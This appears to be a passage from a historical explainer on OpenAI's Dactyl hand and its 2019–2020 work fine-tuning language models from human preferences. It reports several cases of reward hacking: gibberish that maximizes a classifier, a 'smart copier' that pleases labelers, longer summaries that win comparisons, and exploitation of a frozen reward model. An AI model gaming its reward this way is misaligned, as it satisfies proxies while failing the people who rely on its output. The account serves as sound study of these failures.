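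4. In all other episodes the program draws every property from its current range, and the policy trains on the result.

The task thus gets harder only as fast as the policy improves. By the end of training, the simulated Rubik's Cube could measure 4.9 to 6.6 centimeters across and weigh 36 to 158 grams. Gravity could range from 6 to 14 m/s², compared with 9.8 on Earth.

Akkaya and colleagues measured the breadth of the ranges as an entropy:

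$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right)$$

- d is the number of properties that vary.
- φᴴ and φᴸ are the upper and lower limits of property i.

On the block task, entropy rose from −0.88 in the least trained ADR policy tested to 0.39 in the most trained, which makes the average range about 3.6 times as wide (e^1.27 ≈ 3.6). The median number of targets reached on the real hand rose from 0.5 to 42. The gain cannot be attributed to wider ranges alone, because the best policy also trained for much longer and on more machines. A fairer test compared two policies that had each trained for about 14 days with the same settings. The one with hand-picked ranges reached a median of 1 target on the real hand, and the one with ADR reached 11.5.

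### The Rubik's Cube, 2019

Commentators disputed what the cube demonstration proved, because an existing solver program chose the moves and the hand only carried them out. Last Week in AI noted in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand* that OpenAI had said this in its paper and post.

The hand could turn only the top face reliably, so it first had to flip the cube until the right face was on top. In the tests it started with a solved cube and scrambled it in a fixed sequence, which is as hard as solving it and easier to set up. The full sequence took 26 quarter turns and 17 flips. Half of it was equivalent to solving a cube that needs 15 quarter turns. Each policy had ten trials:

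| Training | How the system sensed the faces' angles | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, months | Sensors in the cube | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, months, widest ranges | Sensors in the cube | 60% | 20% |
| ADR, months, widest ranges | Cameras | 20% | 0% |

OpenAI's announcement gave success rates of 60 percent for the half scramble and 20 percent for the full scramble. It did not mention that both figures came from a cube with built-in sensors, which sent the angle of each face to the policy by Bluetooth. With cameras alone, and a cube whose center stickers had a notch cut out, the same policy completed the half scramble twice in ten trials and never completed the full one. The samples were also very small, and six successes in ten trials are compatible with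 a true rate between about 26 and 88 percent. The full scramble was a severe test, since it required 26 quarter turns and nearly every scrambled cube needs fewer. A solve took about four minutes on average, according to the BBC's *Robot hand solves Rubik’s cube, but not the grand challenge*.

The policy also kept adapting while it ran. In 10,000 simulated trials, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at about 4 seconds. The policy slowed down again when the researchers wiped its memory mid-trial, and then recovered. They also put a rubber glove on the real hand, tied some of its fingers together and poked the cube with a toy giraffe. The policy could still turn and flip the cube, but the researchers did not count how often it succeeded.

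Other laboratories developed the method further. The 2026 survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* traces learned in-hand reorientation back to the two OpenAI systems and still calls reinforcement learning in simulation the main method for such skills. Language models now write some of the rewards. In one such system, Eureka, the model's reward functions beat those of human experts in 83 percent of 29 simulated environments.

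### The same PPO and the same Rapid

Andrychowicz and colleagues trained the hand's policy with the distributed version of PPO used for OpenAI Five, the Dota system, "without any modifications". They did change the network, the environment and the settings. This is the best-documented reuse of code in this history. They reported that PPO scaled up easily and needed little tuning.

Adding hardware sped up training more for the hand than it had for the Dota agents in small tests. With eight optimizer GPUs instead of one, and eight times as many processor cores running simulations, the hand reached a given level of skill about 5.5 times as fast, compared with about 2.5 times for Dota. The hand team also saw diminishing returns beyond 16 GPUs.

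| | Block, 2018 | Rubik's Cube, 2019 | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer GPUs | 8 | 64 | up to 1,536 |
| Simulated experience | about 100 years | about 13,000 years | about 40,000 years |
| Training period | 50 hours | several months | ten months |

The cube also kept 920 machines with 32 processor cores each busy with simulation.

The Dota team cited the hand team's work when it introduced Rapid in its December 2019 paper. Like the hand team, it randomized parts of its environment, such as the heroes in each game and the items they bought. The Dota team used surgery to change its network in the middle of a run, while the hand team trained a new network to imitate the old one's choices and value predictions before it went on learning.

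In 2019 the hand team also used Rapid to train its vision network by supervised learning on rendered images. Rapid could therefore be used without PPO, though it still generated training data while the network learned.

### Who built the hand

Several members of the robotics team later worked on language models, so their part in the hand matters. Akkaya and colleagues listed who did what on the 2019 system:

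| Member | Work on the hand |
|---|---|
| Wojciech Zaremba | Led the team and helped set its research directions |
| Bob McGrew | Led parts of the project and helped set its research directions |
| Matthias Plappert | Co-developed the first version of ADR, worked on policy training, led parts of the project |
| Peter Welinder | Worked on the vision network, its ADR and the robot's software, led parts of the project |
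| Lilian Weng | Worked on the vision network, its ADR and the robot's software |
| Jerry Tworek | Built the simulated Rubik's Cube, worked on policy training, improved ADR |
| Jonas Schneider | Built the physical setup with Arthur Petron, worked on infrastructure, led parts of the project |

Alex Ray co-wrote the 2018 paper but not the 2019 one. He had co-written a 2017 paper on domain randomization with Schneider, Zaremba and others. Welinder had come from Dropbox, where he ran the machine learning team, according to Weights & Biases' *Peter Welinder Deep Reinforcement Learning and Robotics*. Marcin Andrychowicz, who worked on both systems, was later the first author of the 2021 comparison of PPO's implementation choices.

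Four people both co-wrote the 2018 paper and worked on OpenAI Five: Rafał Józefowicz, Jakub Pachocki, Schneider and Szymon Sidor. Pachocki and Sidor helped build Rapid, which helps explain how the hand team could use it so early. By 2019 only Schneider was an author on both projects.

The robotics team also had personal ties to the work on human feedback. Ray helped write OpenAI's 2017 announcement of learning from human preferences. Paul Christiano was first author of a 2016 paper with Zaremba, Schneider and Josh Tobin on transferring skills from simulation to real robots. John Schulman commented on drafts of both hand papers. The groups therefore knew each other's work, but no one who wrote the hand papers co-wrote the 2019 paper on GPT-2 and human preferences.

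### The bet on self-generated data

In a 2021 podcast quoted in *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021), Zaremba said that OpenAI had founded its robotics team in the belief that reinforcement learning on self-generated data would take it "very far". He meant progress towards artificial general intelligence, not only robotics. He said this in hindsight, but OpenAI had written much the same in July 2018, when it described Dactyl as completing a full cycle of developing a new algorithm, scaling it up on hard simulated tasks and applying the result to the real world. Repeating that cycle at larger scale was then its "primary route" to more capable AI.

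Dactyl's training data came from simulation, so nobody had to collect or label it and the team could always generate more. But the team had to build the simulated world and then compute every second of experience in it. For the cube, this meant a model with 26 interlocking parts. The policies also learned little beyond the task they were trained on. To handle the prism, the team had to continue training the block policy on the new shape, and 13,000 simulated years with a Rubik's Cube did not teach the hand other tasks, such as opening a jar.

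Language models learn from text that people have already written on almost every subject. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019 while its robotics team was still working on the cube, learned from web pages. It needed no simulator to generate its training data, and a single training run covered many topics. No comparable data existed for robotic hands. In the 2021 podcast, which VentureBeat reported on in *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, Zaremba said this lack of data had held robotics back.

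## GPT-2 fine-tuned from human preferences, 2019

In September 2019, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Ziegler and colleagues used PPO to train the model on people's choices between pieces of text. Their paper was the first from OpenAI to combine a language model, a reward model and PPO. A few thousand labels were enough to change GPT-2's writing style, but a model trained on 60,000 labels to summarize articles learned mostly to copy sentences from them.

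### Safety researchers and a language model

Most of the paper's eight authors came from OpenAI's safety work. Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown had co-written the 2017 paper on human preferences, and Geoffrey Irving had worked with Amodei on its 2018 sequel. Daniel Ziegler had dropped out of a machine learning PhD at Stanford. *PhD or programming* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) reports that he applied to OpenAI because he wanted to help align AI with human interests. He worked there as an engineer on the alignment team, according to *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022). Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu had worked on language models and were the first two names on the GPT-2 paper, which Amodei had also co-written.

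Ziegler and colleagues thanked two people from the Dota 2 project, neither of them for work on reinforcement learning. Scott Gray helped with low-precision training, which saves memory and time by storing numbers less exactly. Shariq Hashme, a co-author of the Dota 2 paper, was by then at Scale AI, the company that supplied the labels.

One of the researchers' two reasons for the project was to improve language models. A model that learns only by imitating text gets no correction for the mistakes it makes when it writes on its own. Reinforcement learning can correct them, but the automatic scores others had used as rewards were poor substitutes for human judgment. For a conversation, even the goal is hard to define without the person taking part.

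The other reason was safety. OpenAI's safety researchers had proposed ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Such methods require machines and people to talk to each other. In the 2019 announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, the team said it wanted to move safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans". It considered the Atari games and simulated robots of 2017 too simple to capture what people express in language.

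### From four options to a score

The training has three steps, and a fourth when people keep labeling while the policy trains:

1. GPT-2 writes four continuations of the same text, and a person picks the best.
2. A copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer learns to predict the choices. This is the reward model.
3. Another copy of GPT-2, the policy, trains with PPO to earn high scores from the reward model.
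4. People compare the policy's new outputs, and the researchers retrain the reward model on all the labels so far.

OpenAI fine-tuned the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Freelancers hired through Scale AI chose among four continuations of the same opening text. In 2017 contractors had compared two clips at a time, but here labelers had to read the opening text however many continuations followed, so offering four gave more information for the effort. The team had first tried asking for scores from 1 to 10, but good labelers often used the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the model changed. When most scores were 7s and 8s, people could also fool the quality checks with simple strategies.

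The reward model turns its scores for the four options into probabilities:

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

- x is the opening text, and y₀ to y₃ are the four continuations.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for a continuation.
- b is the option that the person chose.

If the reward model scores the four options at 1.0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, it gives the first about a 46 percent chance of being picked. With only two options, this calculation would be the Bradley–Terry formula used in 2017. Training raises the probability of the option the person picked. The model goes through the labels only once, so that it doesn't memorize them.

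In the Atari work, the reward model scored every step. Here it reads the opening and the continuation together, and Hugging Face found that the code uses only its output at the last token. Ziegler and colleagues then rescaled the scores so that the original GPT-2's texts averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A reward of 2 therefore means that a text scored two standard deviations above the original GPT-2's average.

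PPO then ran for 2 million episodes, each consisting of one opening and one continuation. It used batches of 1,024 episodes for the style tasks and 512 for the summaries, with PPO2's usual four passes over each batch, or about 7,800 updates for the style tasks. The policy generated 400 texts for each of the 5,000 human comparisons used to train the reward model, so almost all of its feedback came from that model's predictions.

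The policy and the reward model both started as GPT-2 but were trained separately. The team tried several times to combine them, hoping that a shared network would make the reward model harder for the policy to exploit. These attempts failed because the policy had 2 million episodes to learn from, while the reward model had at most 60,000 labels. Maintaining the performance of both required many passes over those labels, which made the reward model overfit.

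Fine-tuning GPT-2 required far less computing power than training OpenAI Five. Hugging Face reports that the public code, which trains the smallest GPT-2, splits each batch across eight GPUs. OpenAI Five's optimizers used up to 1,536 GPUs.

### The KL penalty

A policy trained only to maximize the reward model's score soon stops producing English. Ziegler and colleagues showed this using a sentiment classifier as the reward. The policy reached an average score of about +8, which corresponds to a 99.97 percent chance that the text is positive, with strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly". Adding a bonus for varied output made the text more varied, but it was still gibberish.

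Their solution was to subtract a penalty for moving away from the original GPT-2:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

- R is the reward that PPO maximizes.
- r is the reward model's score.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy writes y after x.
- ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model does.
- β sets the strength of the penalty.

If a summary scores 2 and its log ratio is 10, the reward is 2 − 1 = 1.0 with β = 0.1, the value for news articles, and 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 with β = 0.03, the value for Reddit posts. A log ratio of 10 means that the policy is about 22,000 times as likely as GPT-2 to write this exact summary. Over a summary of 75 tokens, this takes an average increase of only 14 percent in the probability of each token.

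Averaged over the policy's outputs, the log ratio is the KL divergence between the policy and the original model, which gives the penalty its name. The best possible policy under this reward has a simple form:

$$\pi_{opt}(y|x) \propto \rho(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy multiplies GPT-2's probability for each text by a factor that grows with the text's score. An extra 0.1 of score raises a text's probability relative to other texts by a factor of 2.7 when β = 0.1 and 28 when β = 0.03. A text to which GPT-2 gave almost no probability needs a very high score to become common.

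Ziegler and colleagues gave the penalty three functions. It kept the outputs varied and kept the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores were reliable. In the style tasks it also defined part of the goal, since the labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. The team adjusted β automatically during training in the style tasks only, because runs with the same β could end up at very different distances from GPT-2.

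The penalty came from outside OpenAI. Ziegler and colleagues credited it to Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, who worked at Google Brain and several universities. They had trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, then used reinforcement learning to teach it rules of music theory. Their objective was

$$\mathbb{E}[r]/c - D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)$$

Multiplying it by c gives Ziegler and colleagues' reward, with c in place of β. In the original network's output, 63 percent of notes belonged to an excessively repeated passage. After training with the penalty, almost none did. When a network was trained on the music rules without the penalty, the original network gave its notes about the same probability as random ones. The penalty did not stop every exploit. When Jaques and colleagues used the method to design drug-like molecules, the network scored well by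 writing a single nitrogen atom or a long chain of carbon atoms, and they had to add penalties for both by hand.

The fine-tuning method draws on KL control, an older branch of control theory. An agent that learns Dota from scratch does not need the KL penalty, because it has no earlier model to stay close to.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues had meanwhile applied the penalty to chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). They took their rewards from how people reacted in conversation, such as the sentiment of their replies and the length of the chat. They argued that asking people to press a button for good answers does not scale. Ziegler and colleagues adopted the penalty but asked people for feedback directly.

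### Five thousand labels for style

For the style tasks, the team first fine-tuned GPT-2 on BookCorpus, a large collection of books. The policy then received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens and wrote 24 more. In one task the labelers chose the most "positive and happy" continuation, and in the other the most "vividly descriptive" one.

Before using human labelers, the team tested the method on a known goal. A program took the labelers' place and always chose the continuation that a sentiment classifier, trained on Amazon reviews, rated most positive. A small GPT-2 trained on a reward learned from 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices scored nearly as high as one trained directly on the classifier's score. As in 2017, the learned reward sometimes sped up early training.

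Five thousand comparisons by real labelers were enough. For each row below, three labelers judged continuations of each of 1,024 excerpts. The percentages show how often the majority preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels collected before training began.

| Compared with | Positive sentiment | Vivid description |
|---|---|---|
| The model before reinforcement learning | 88% | 86% |
| A model trained on the review classifier's score | 77% | not tested |
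| A model trained on 20,000 labels | 48% | 47% |
| A model trained on 5,000 labels, with new ones arriving during training | 50% | 48% |

(In their introduction Ziegler and colleagues give a single figure of 86 percent for the style tasks. The 88 percent for sentiment comes from their detailed results, and OpenAI repeated it in the announcement.)

The second row shows a small version of the CoastRunners problem. The classifier's score was a plausible measure of positive sentiment, but the classifier was trained on product reviews, and the policy that maximized its score wrote fiction with something like a reviewer's enthusiasm. In one excerpt, a woman rises calmly to face a man called Gunnar, and this policy's continuation begins "I love this. I love this whole room." The model trained on people's choices continued the same excerpt by having the two characters smile at each other.

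The same pool of people supplied the training labels and judged the results. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous", because it shows that the policy satisfied the labelers but not that the labelers wanted the right thing. The difference mattered a great deal for summaries but probably matters little for style, where anyone can read the samples and see that they are more cheerful.

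### Summaries that beat the human ones

The team used two datasets, TL;DR and CNN/Daily Mail. TL;DR contains Reddit posts with summaries by the people who posted them, and is named after the abbreviation for "too long; didn't read". CNN/Daily Mail contains news articles with summaries. The policy took up to 500 tokens of input and generated up to 75. It started from plain GPT-2 and was never given the human summaries.

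After training on 60,000 labels, it won these shares of the comparisons:

| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 after supervised fine-tuning on human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning | 80% | 74% |
| The human summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

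Ziegler and colleagues found the fourth row worrying because a program that only copied the opening of each text did even better than the model (last row). Taken alone, the fourth row would suggest that the model summarizes far better than people do.

They then measured how much of each model's output came straight from the source, and checked the accuracy of 30 summaries per model and dataset themselves:

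| Model | Sentences copied whole, Reddit / news | Accurate summaries out of 30, Reddit / news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 |
| Reinforcement learning on 60,000 labels | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 |
| Human summaries | 1% / 3% | not checked |

The model trained with reinforcement learning had become what the team called a "smart copier" that chose what to copy. It began its summaries of Reddit posts with the post's first three words 28 percent of the time, but only 0.2 percent of the time when the post opened with a greeting or filler such as "hey" or "okay". The original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so the reward model may have taught the fine-tuned model only to copy.

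Copying helped keep summaries accurate, since a sentence copied whole from an article usually stays true. The other models wrote summaries that sounded natural but were often false, because they swapped names or ran separate sentences together.

The team also reported ROUGE, an automatic score that counts how many words and short phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. The copier scored worse than supervised fine-tuning on both datasets, and supervised fine-tuning combined with reinforcement learning scored best. The labelers ranked the methods in almost the reverse order.

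### Why the labelers chose copies

OpenAI instructed labelers to reject summaries containing information that wasn't in the text, but gave them no instructions about copying. GPT-2 already copied sentences occasionally, and labelers tended to pick them because they were accurate. The reward model learned to score copied sentences highly, and PPO made them more frequent.

This explains why the policy copied, but not why labelers preferred copies to good human summaries. OpenAI's researchers disagreed with the labelers and found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message, though not in every case. They attributed the labelers' preference to how quickly copies can be checked. It takes effort to judge whether a paraphrase is faithful, but anyone can see at a glance that a sentence also appears in the article. OpenAI's announcement described the labelers' rule as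 "if the summary copies, then select it".

Figures on agreement fit this explanation. The table shows how often two people picked the same option out of four, for texts from the original GPT-2:

| Pair | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| An author and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |
| Random choice | 25% | 25% |

On sentiment, labelers agreed with the authors at least as often as with each other, as one would expect if the labelers were doing the same task somewhat carelessly. On summaries, they agreed with each other more than with the authors, which suggests that they shared a standard different from the authors'. But the samples are small, and the author–labeler figures have an error of about five points either way.

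The reward model had accurately learned a mistake, as one had in 2017 when a simulated hand only seemed to grasp an object. Optimization amplified a slight preference for copying in GPT-2's early attempts until the model did little else. To fix this, the researchers had to change what they asked the labelers to do and how they checked the work.

### Labels during training or in batches

The main summarization runs collected labels while the policy trained, as Christiano and colleagues had recommended in 2017. Ziegler and colleagues set a schedule under which most of the new labels had to arrive early:

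$$s = 1-(1-f)^2$$

- f is the fraction of the 2 million episodes that the policy has completed.
- s is the share of the additional labels, those that people give after training has begun, that the program must have received by then.

Halfway through training, three quarters of the additional labels had to be in. Training paused if they were late. The program always kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for answers and retrained the reward model 19 times. A label typically came back about 30 minutes after the policy wrote the text.

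Collecting labels during training brought no gain on the style tasks. For summaries, the policy trained this way beat one trained on 60,000 labels collected in advance, winning 64 percent of comparisons on Reddit posts and 65 percent on news. The paper's introduction gives 71 percent for Reddit. The researchers doubted how much such margins meant, because results varied between runs and they couldn't afford to repeat runs that used human labelers. In the same set of comparisons, the model trained on 60,000 labels won only 40 percent of the time on Reddit posts against one trained on 30,000.

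Collecting labels during training had clearer drawbacks. Labeling, reward training and policy training depended on one another, so a bug in any of them broke the whole run. To find a bug, the researchers usually had to run one part of the system on its own. Quality control suffered most, because the reward model might already have learned from a poor labeler's answers by the time Scale AI identified that person, which it did by mixing in questions with known answers and removing freelancers who did badly on them. The team often noticed a drop in quality only after a run had ended, and it blamed this setup for its failure to catch the copying.

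The researchers planned to work in batches from then on. People would label a large batch of texts from the original model, and the researchers would train a reward model on the labels, freeze it, and use it to train the policy. They would then collect the next batch from the new policy. This would leave time to check each batch carefully. They also suggested asking people to describe what was wrong with a summary instead of choosing between several flawed ones, since two people who disagree about which flaw is worst may still agree that both flaws are real.

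Collecting human labels in batches delays only the labels. The policy still trains on text it has just generated, as PPO requires, so batching doesn't conflict with the OpenAI Five team's lesson to keep training data as fresh as possible.

### The flipped sign

One failure came from a bug rather than from the labelers' judgment. While reorganizing the code, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, which trained the policy in the sentiment task to produce the texts people liked least. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that reversing the reward would usually produce incoherent text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy kept producing natural language while it optimized for negative sentiment.

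The instructions had told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even when its tone was positive. The policy quickly learned to write only such text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" proposed letting any labeler who saw something badly wrong stop the training run, just as any worker in a Toyota factory can pull a cord to stop the assembly line. The episode also shows that a reward model that has learned what people dislike can be used to train a language model to produce it.

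### Rerunning the code

OpenAI published the code and some of the labels. Hugging Face's 2023 rewrite matched the original learning curves for the style tasks. To run the original program for comparison, the team had to substitute similar datasets for part of OpenAI's data, which had been lost or corrupted. The old software also ran only on a machine with eight GPUs of one particular type, which a single cloud provider rented out for about \$31 an hour.

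The summaries were harder, and one training run took almost four days, which would cost nearly \$3,000 at that price. The reward rose during training, but the team struggled to get the model to copy intelligently, as OpenAI's had, and its samples showed signs of overfitting. Two independent programs now provide evidence that the method can change a model's style, but the copying percentages come only from OpenAI's runs.

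According to its front page, OpenAI's *lm-human-preferences* code is archived and may no longer work because the files it needs moved from Google's cloud service to Microsoft's. Other programmers have implemented the method in newer tools, including trlX, an open library for large-scale RLHF. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF* describes trlX as handling the reinforcement learning stage of the 2019 process so that researchers don't have to write it themselves.

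### The same idea in Darmstadt

In the same month, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) at the Technical University of Darmstadt and Bar-Ilan University also learned a reward for summaries from people. Their paper, *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, used ratings that other researchers had collected a year earlier for 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles.

The Darmstadt team first found that ROUGE was a poor reward. Its correlation with people's ratings of individual summaries was between 0.26 and 0.29, and fewer than half of the summaries it ranked as good were good. Their reward model used BERT, a language model from Google, to represent the article and the summary, and a small network on top to produce a score. It worked best when they trained it on pairs of summaries with the formula Christiano and colleagues had used, reaching a correlation of about 0.5.

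Böhm and colleagues then trained two existing summarization systems on the learned reward. One builds summaries entirely from sentences in the article. Five readers gave its summaries of 30 articles an average rating of 2.52 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.27 and 1.66 for two leading systems. The other system rephrases the sentences it selects. On 20 articles, training it on the learned reward produced the better summary 75 percent of the time, and training it on ROUGE did so 15 percent of the time. Rephrasing still caused errors like those of GPT-2. One summary said the boxer Mayweather had promised to be on time, when his opponent, Pacquiao, had made the promise.

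Böhm and colleagues recruited new readers for these tests, so their results show more clearly than OpenAI's that the learned reward matched what people in general want, although the tests were tiny. But their better system was designed to copy text from the article, and they had manually added a bonus for choosing any of its first three sentences. OpenAI's labelers had also preferred opening sentences.

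Ziegler and colleagues described the Darmstadt paper as concurrent work that studied news summaries in more detail. They saw their own contribution as learning from human feedback on more tasks and at larger scale, with a large language model as both policy and reward model. They also cited earlier experiments that used human judgments to train translation and dialogue systems. Instead of PPO, one Darmstadt system used an actor-critic algorithm related to A2C, and the other used a method that estimates the value of unfinished summaries.

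## Summarization from human feedback, 2020

In September 2020, a year after the GPT-2 paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues) returned to summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. It kept the core of the 2019 method but changed much of the rest. Most of the changes addressed problems from 2019, above all the copying.

### The Reflection team

Paul Christiano led the Reflection team, the OpenAI group behind the paper. Six of the paper's nine authors had also worked on the 2019 paper: Nisan Stiennon, Jeffrey Wu, Daniel Ziegler, Alec Radford, Dario Amodei and Christiano. Long Ouyang, Ryan Lowe and Chelsea Voss were new. Two of the 2019 authors, Tom Brown and Geoffrey Irving, were not on the new paper. Brown had helped train the pretrained models that the team started from. The team thanked Irving for his guidance on earlier versions of the project,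 and several veterans of the Dota 2 project for computing infrastructure and fast GPU code.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano later described how the language work began. He planned to move to language models after the 2017 Atari and robot experiments and finish in the first half of 2018, a schedule he called about 2.5 times too optimistic. Radford helped him build a prototype in mid-2017 with LSTMs, an older type of network, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Irving joined OpenAI around the same time, convinced that language models were the most important place to study human feedback, and in 2018 he started a larger team to fine-tune them. If Christiano's memory is right, he made the plan while the Dota team was still training its one-on-one bot, so the success of OpenAI Five cannot have prompted it.

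The team's interests went beyond summaries. In *Writeup*, Barnes and Christiano describe how a group called Reflection-Humans spent the second half of 2019 looking for ways to get correct answers from experts when the judge is not an expert. Summarization was an easier case, since a labeler can read a Reddit post and decide which of two summaries is better.

### What changed after 2019

| | GPT-2, 2019 | Summarization, 2020 |
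|---|---|---|
| Timing of labels | While the policy trained | In large batches between training runs |
| Labelers | Freelancers hired through Scale AI | About 80 contractors in direct contact with the researchers |
| Question | Which of four texts is best? | Which of two summaries is better? |
| Model size | 774 million parameters | 1.3 and 6.7 billion |
| Starting point of the policy | Plain GPT-2 in the main runs | A model already fine-tuned on human summaries |
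| Value predictions | A small extra layer on the policy | A separate network |
| PPO episodes | 2 million | 1 million |

Ziegler and colleagues had already planned the move to batches. The researchers now alternated between sending out comparisons for labeling and retraining their models on all the data collected so far.

Contact with labelers changed even more. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that the labelers of 2019 had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average. This time the researchers read many summaries themselves, wrote down what they meant by quality, answered questions in a shared chat room and held video calls with individual labelers. They paid by the hour rather than by the summary, so labelers did not earn more by hurrying.

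On a subset of the comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time (±2 points). Researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time. Across all the comparisons used to train the reward models, labelers agreed with researchers about 73 percent of the time.

These figures need adjusting before they can stand beside those of 2019, because two people choosing at random agree half the time when there are two options and a quarter of the time when there are four. Dividing the agreement above chance by the most that anyone could achieve above chance gives a rough common scale:

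| Pair | 2019, four options | 2020, two options |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler and researcher | 38% raw, 17% of the possible gain over chance | 77% raw, 54% |
| Two researchers | 61% raw, 48% | 73% raw, 46% |

The researchers agreed with one another about as well in both years, but the labelers' agreement with them roughly tripled. The labelers' agreement is still 46 percent using the lower figure for the whole training set. The texts differed between the years and the 2019 samples were small, so only the size of the jump is reliable.

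Stiennon and colleagues published 64,832 comparisons, only slightly more than the 60,000 labels behind each of the main summarization models of 2019. A choice between two summaries also carries at most one bit of information, while the choices among four used in 2019 could carry up to two. The better summaries of 2020 therefore did not come from more human feedback. Larger models and a better starting point could explain some of the improvement.

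The starting point was a GPT-3-style model fine-tuned on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. The team had filtered the TL;DR dataset to about 123,000 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, to reduce the effect of length. The reward model and the policy both began as copies of this supervised model. The KL penalty therefore measured how far the policy had moved from a model that already wrote summaries. In 2019, it had measured the distance from a general model of web text, from which a policy could learn to copy about as easily as to summarize.

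### A separate value network

The 2019 program had followed the Baselines default and used a single network, GPT-2, for both the policy and the value predictions, with only a thin extra layer for the values.

This arrangement risks damaging a pretrained model. The extra layer starts at zero, so it predicts a reward of 0 after every token. If the finished summaries score 2 or −3, the errors are large, and training corrects them by changing the extra layer and, once that layer is no longer zero, the weights underneath it. Those weights also hold the model's grammar, vocabulary and knowledge, and the squared error of the value predictions has no term that preserves them.

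PPO's safeguards don't prevent this damage. The clip applies to the policy's objective, so it doesn't limit how much the value error changes the shared weights. The KL penalty is part of the reward, so it can correct the policy only after its text has started to drift.

An agent that learns a game from scratch does not have this problem, because its weights start out random and it has no skill for a large early value error to destroy. Sharing weights can even help, since the features that predict the score in Pong, such as the position of the ball, are also useful for choosing a move. Dactyl also used separate policy and value networks, but it did so to let the value network use exact simulator data that the real hand could not supply.

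Stiennon and colleagues gave the value network its own weights and initialized it as a copy of the reward model. In their comparison, the separate network earned clearly more reward than the shared network of 2019. Starting from the reward model also makes sense because the reward model scores a finished summary, and the value network predicts that score while the summary is still incomplete.

A PPO run uses a lot of memory because it needs four networks: the policy, the value network, the reward model and the original supervised model for the KL penalty. In the larger run, each network had 6.7 billion parameters.

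### Results on Reddit posts and news

In the main test, labelers chose between a model's summary and the one the Reddit user had written. They preferred the summary from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model ten times larger. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback reached about 70 percent.

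Summaries that simply copied a post's opening sentences had beaten the 2019 models, but they did poorly on the Reddit posts used in 2020, even though both datasets came from the same source.

The labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models trained on human feedback came to write the longest summaries the program allowed. To estimate the effect of length, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from the policy that had written the summary and the ratio of the two summaries' lengths. When they set the ratio to one, the score of the 6.7-billion-parameter model fell from 70 to about 65 percent, so length explains a minority of the gain. This is still a mild case of a policy finding an easy way to please its judges, and the filter on the dataset did not prevent it.

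Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coverage of the post, coherence and overall quality. The 6.7-billion-parameter model got a perfect overall score 45 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the human-written summaries and 20 percent for the supervised model of the same size. The largest improvement was in coverage. OpenAI acknowledged that the models could still write inaccurate summaries.

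The same models then summarized CNN and Daily Mail articles, which are more than twice as long as the Reddit posts, without further training. The paper calls the results nearly as good as the human summaries in that dataset, while OpenAI's announcement says the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored higher than the human summaries after adjusting for length. These summaries were a weak standard of comparison, because labelers preferred the first three sentences of an article to its official summary. That preference is one reason the team had moved its training to Reddit.

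The headline comparison is open to a similar doubt. The supervised models were trained to imitate Reddit users, some of whom summarize their own posts badly, and a model trained this way can hardly do much better than its examples. A fairer baseline would have been a supervised model trained on good summaries bought with the same money. The researchers did not run that test because of its cost. Their result shows that 65,000 comparisons improved summaries more than a tenfold increase in model size did, but not that comparisons are a better use of money than well-written examples.

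### Harder optimization, worse summaries

Ibarz and colleagues had found in Atari that policies could learn to exploit the errors of a frozen reward model, and the batch method brought back this danger. In 2020 the reward model stayed fixed through a million episodes, and the KL penalty was the main safeguard against such exploitation.

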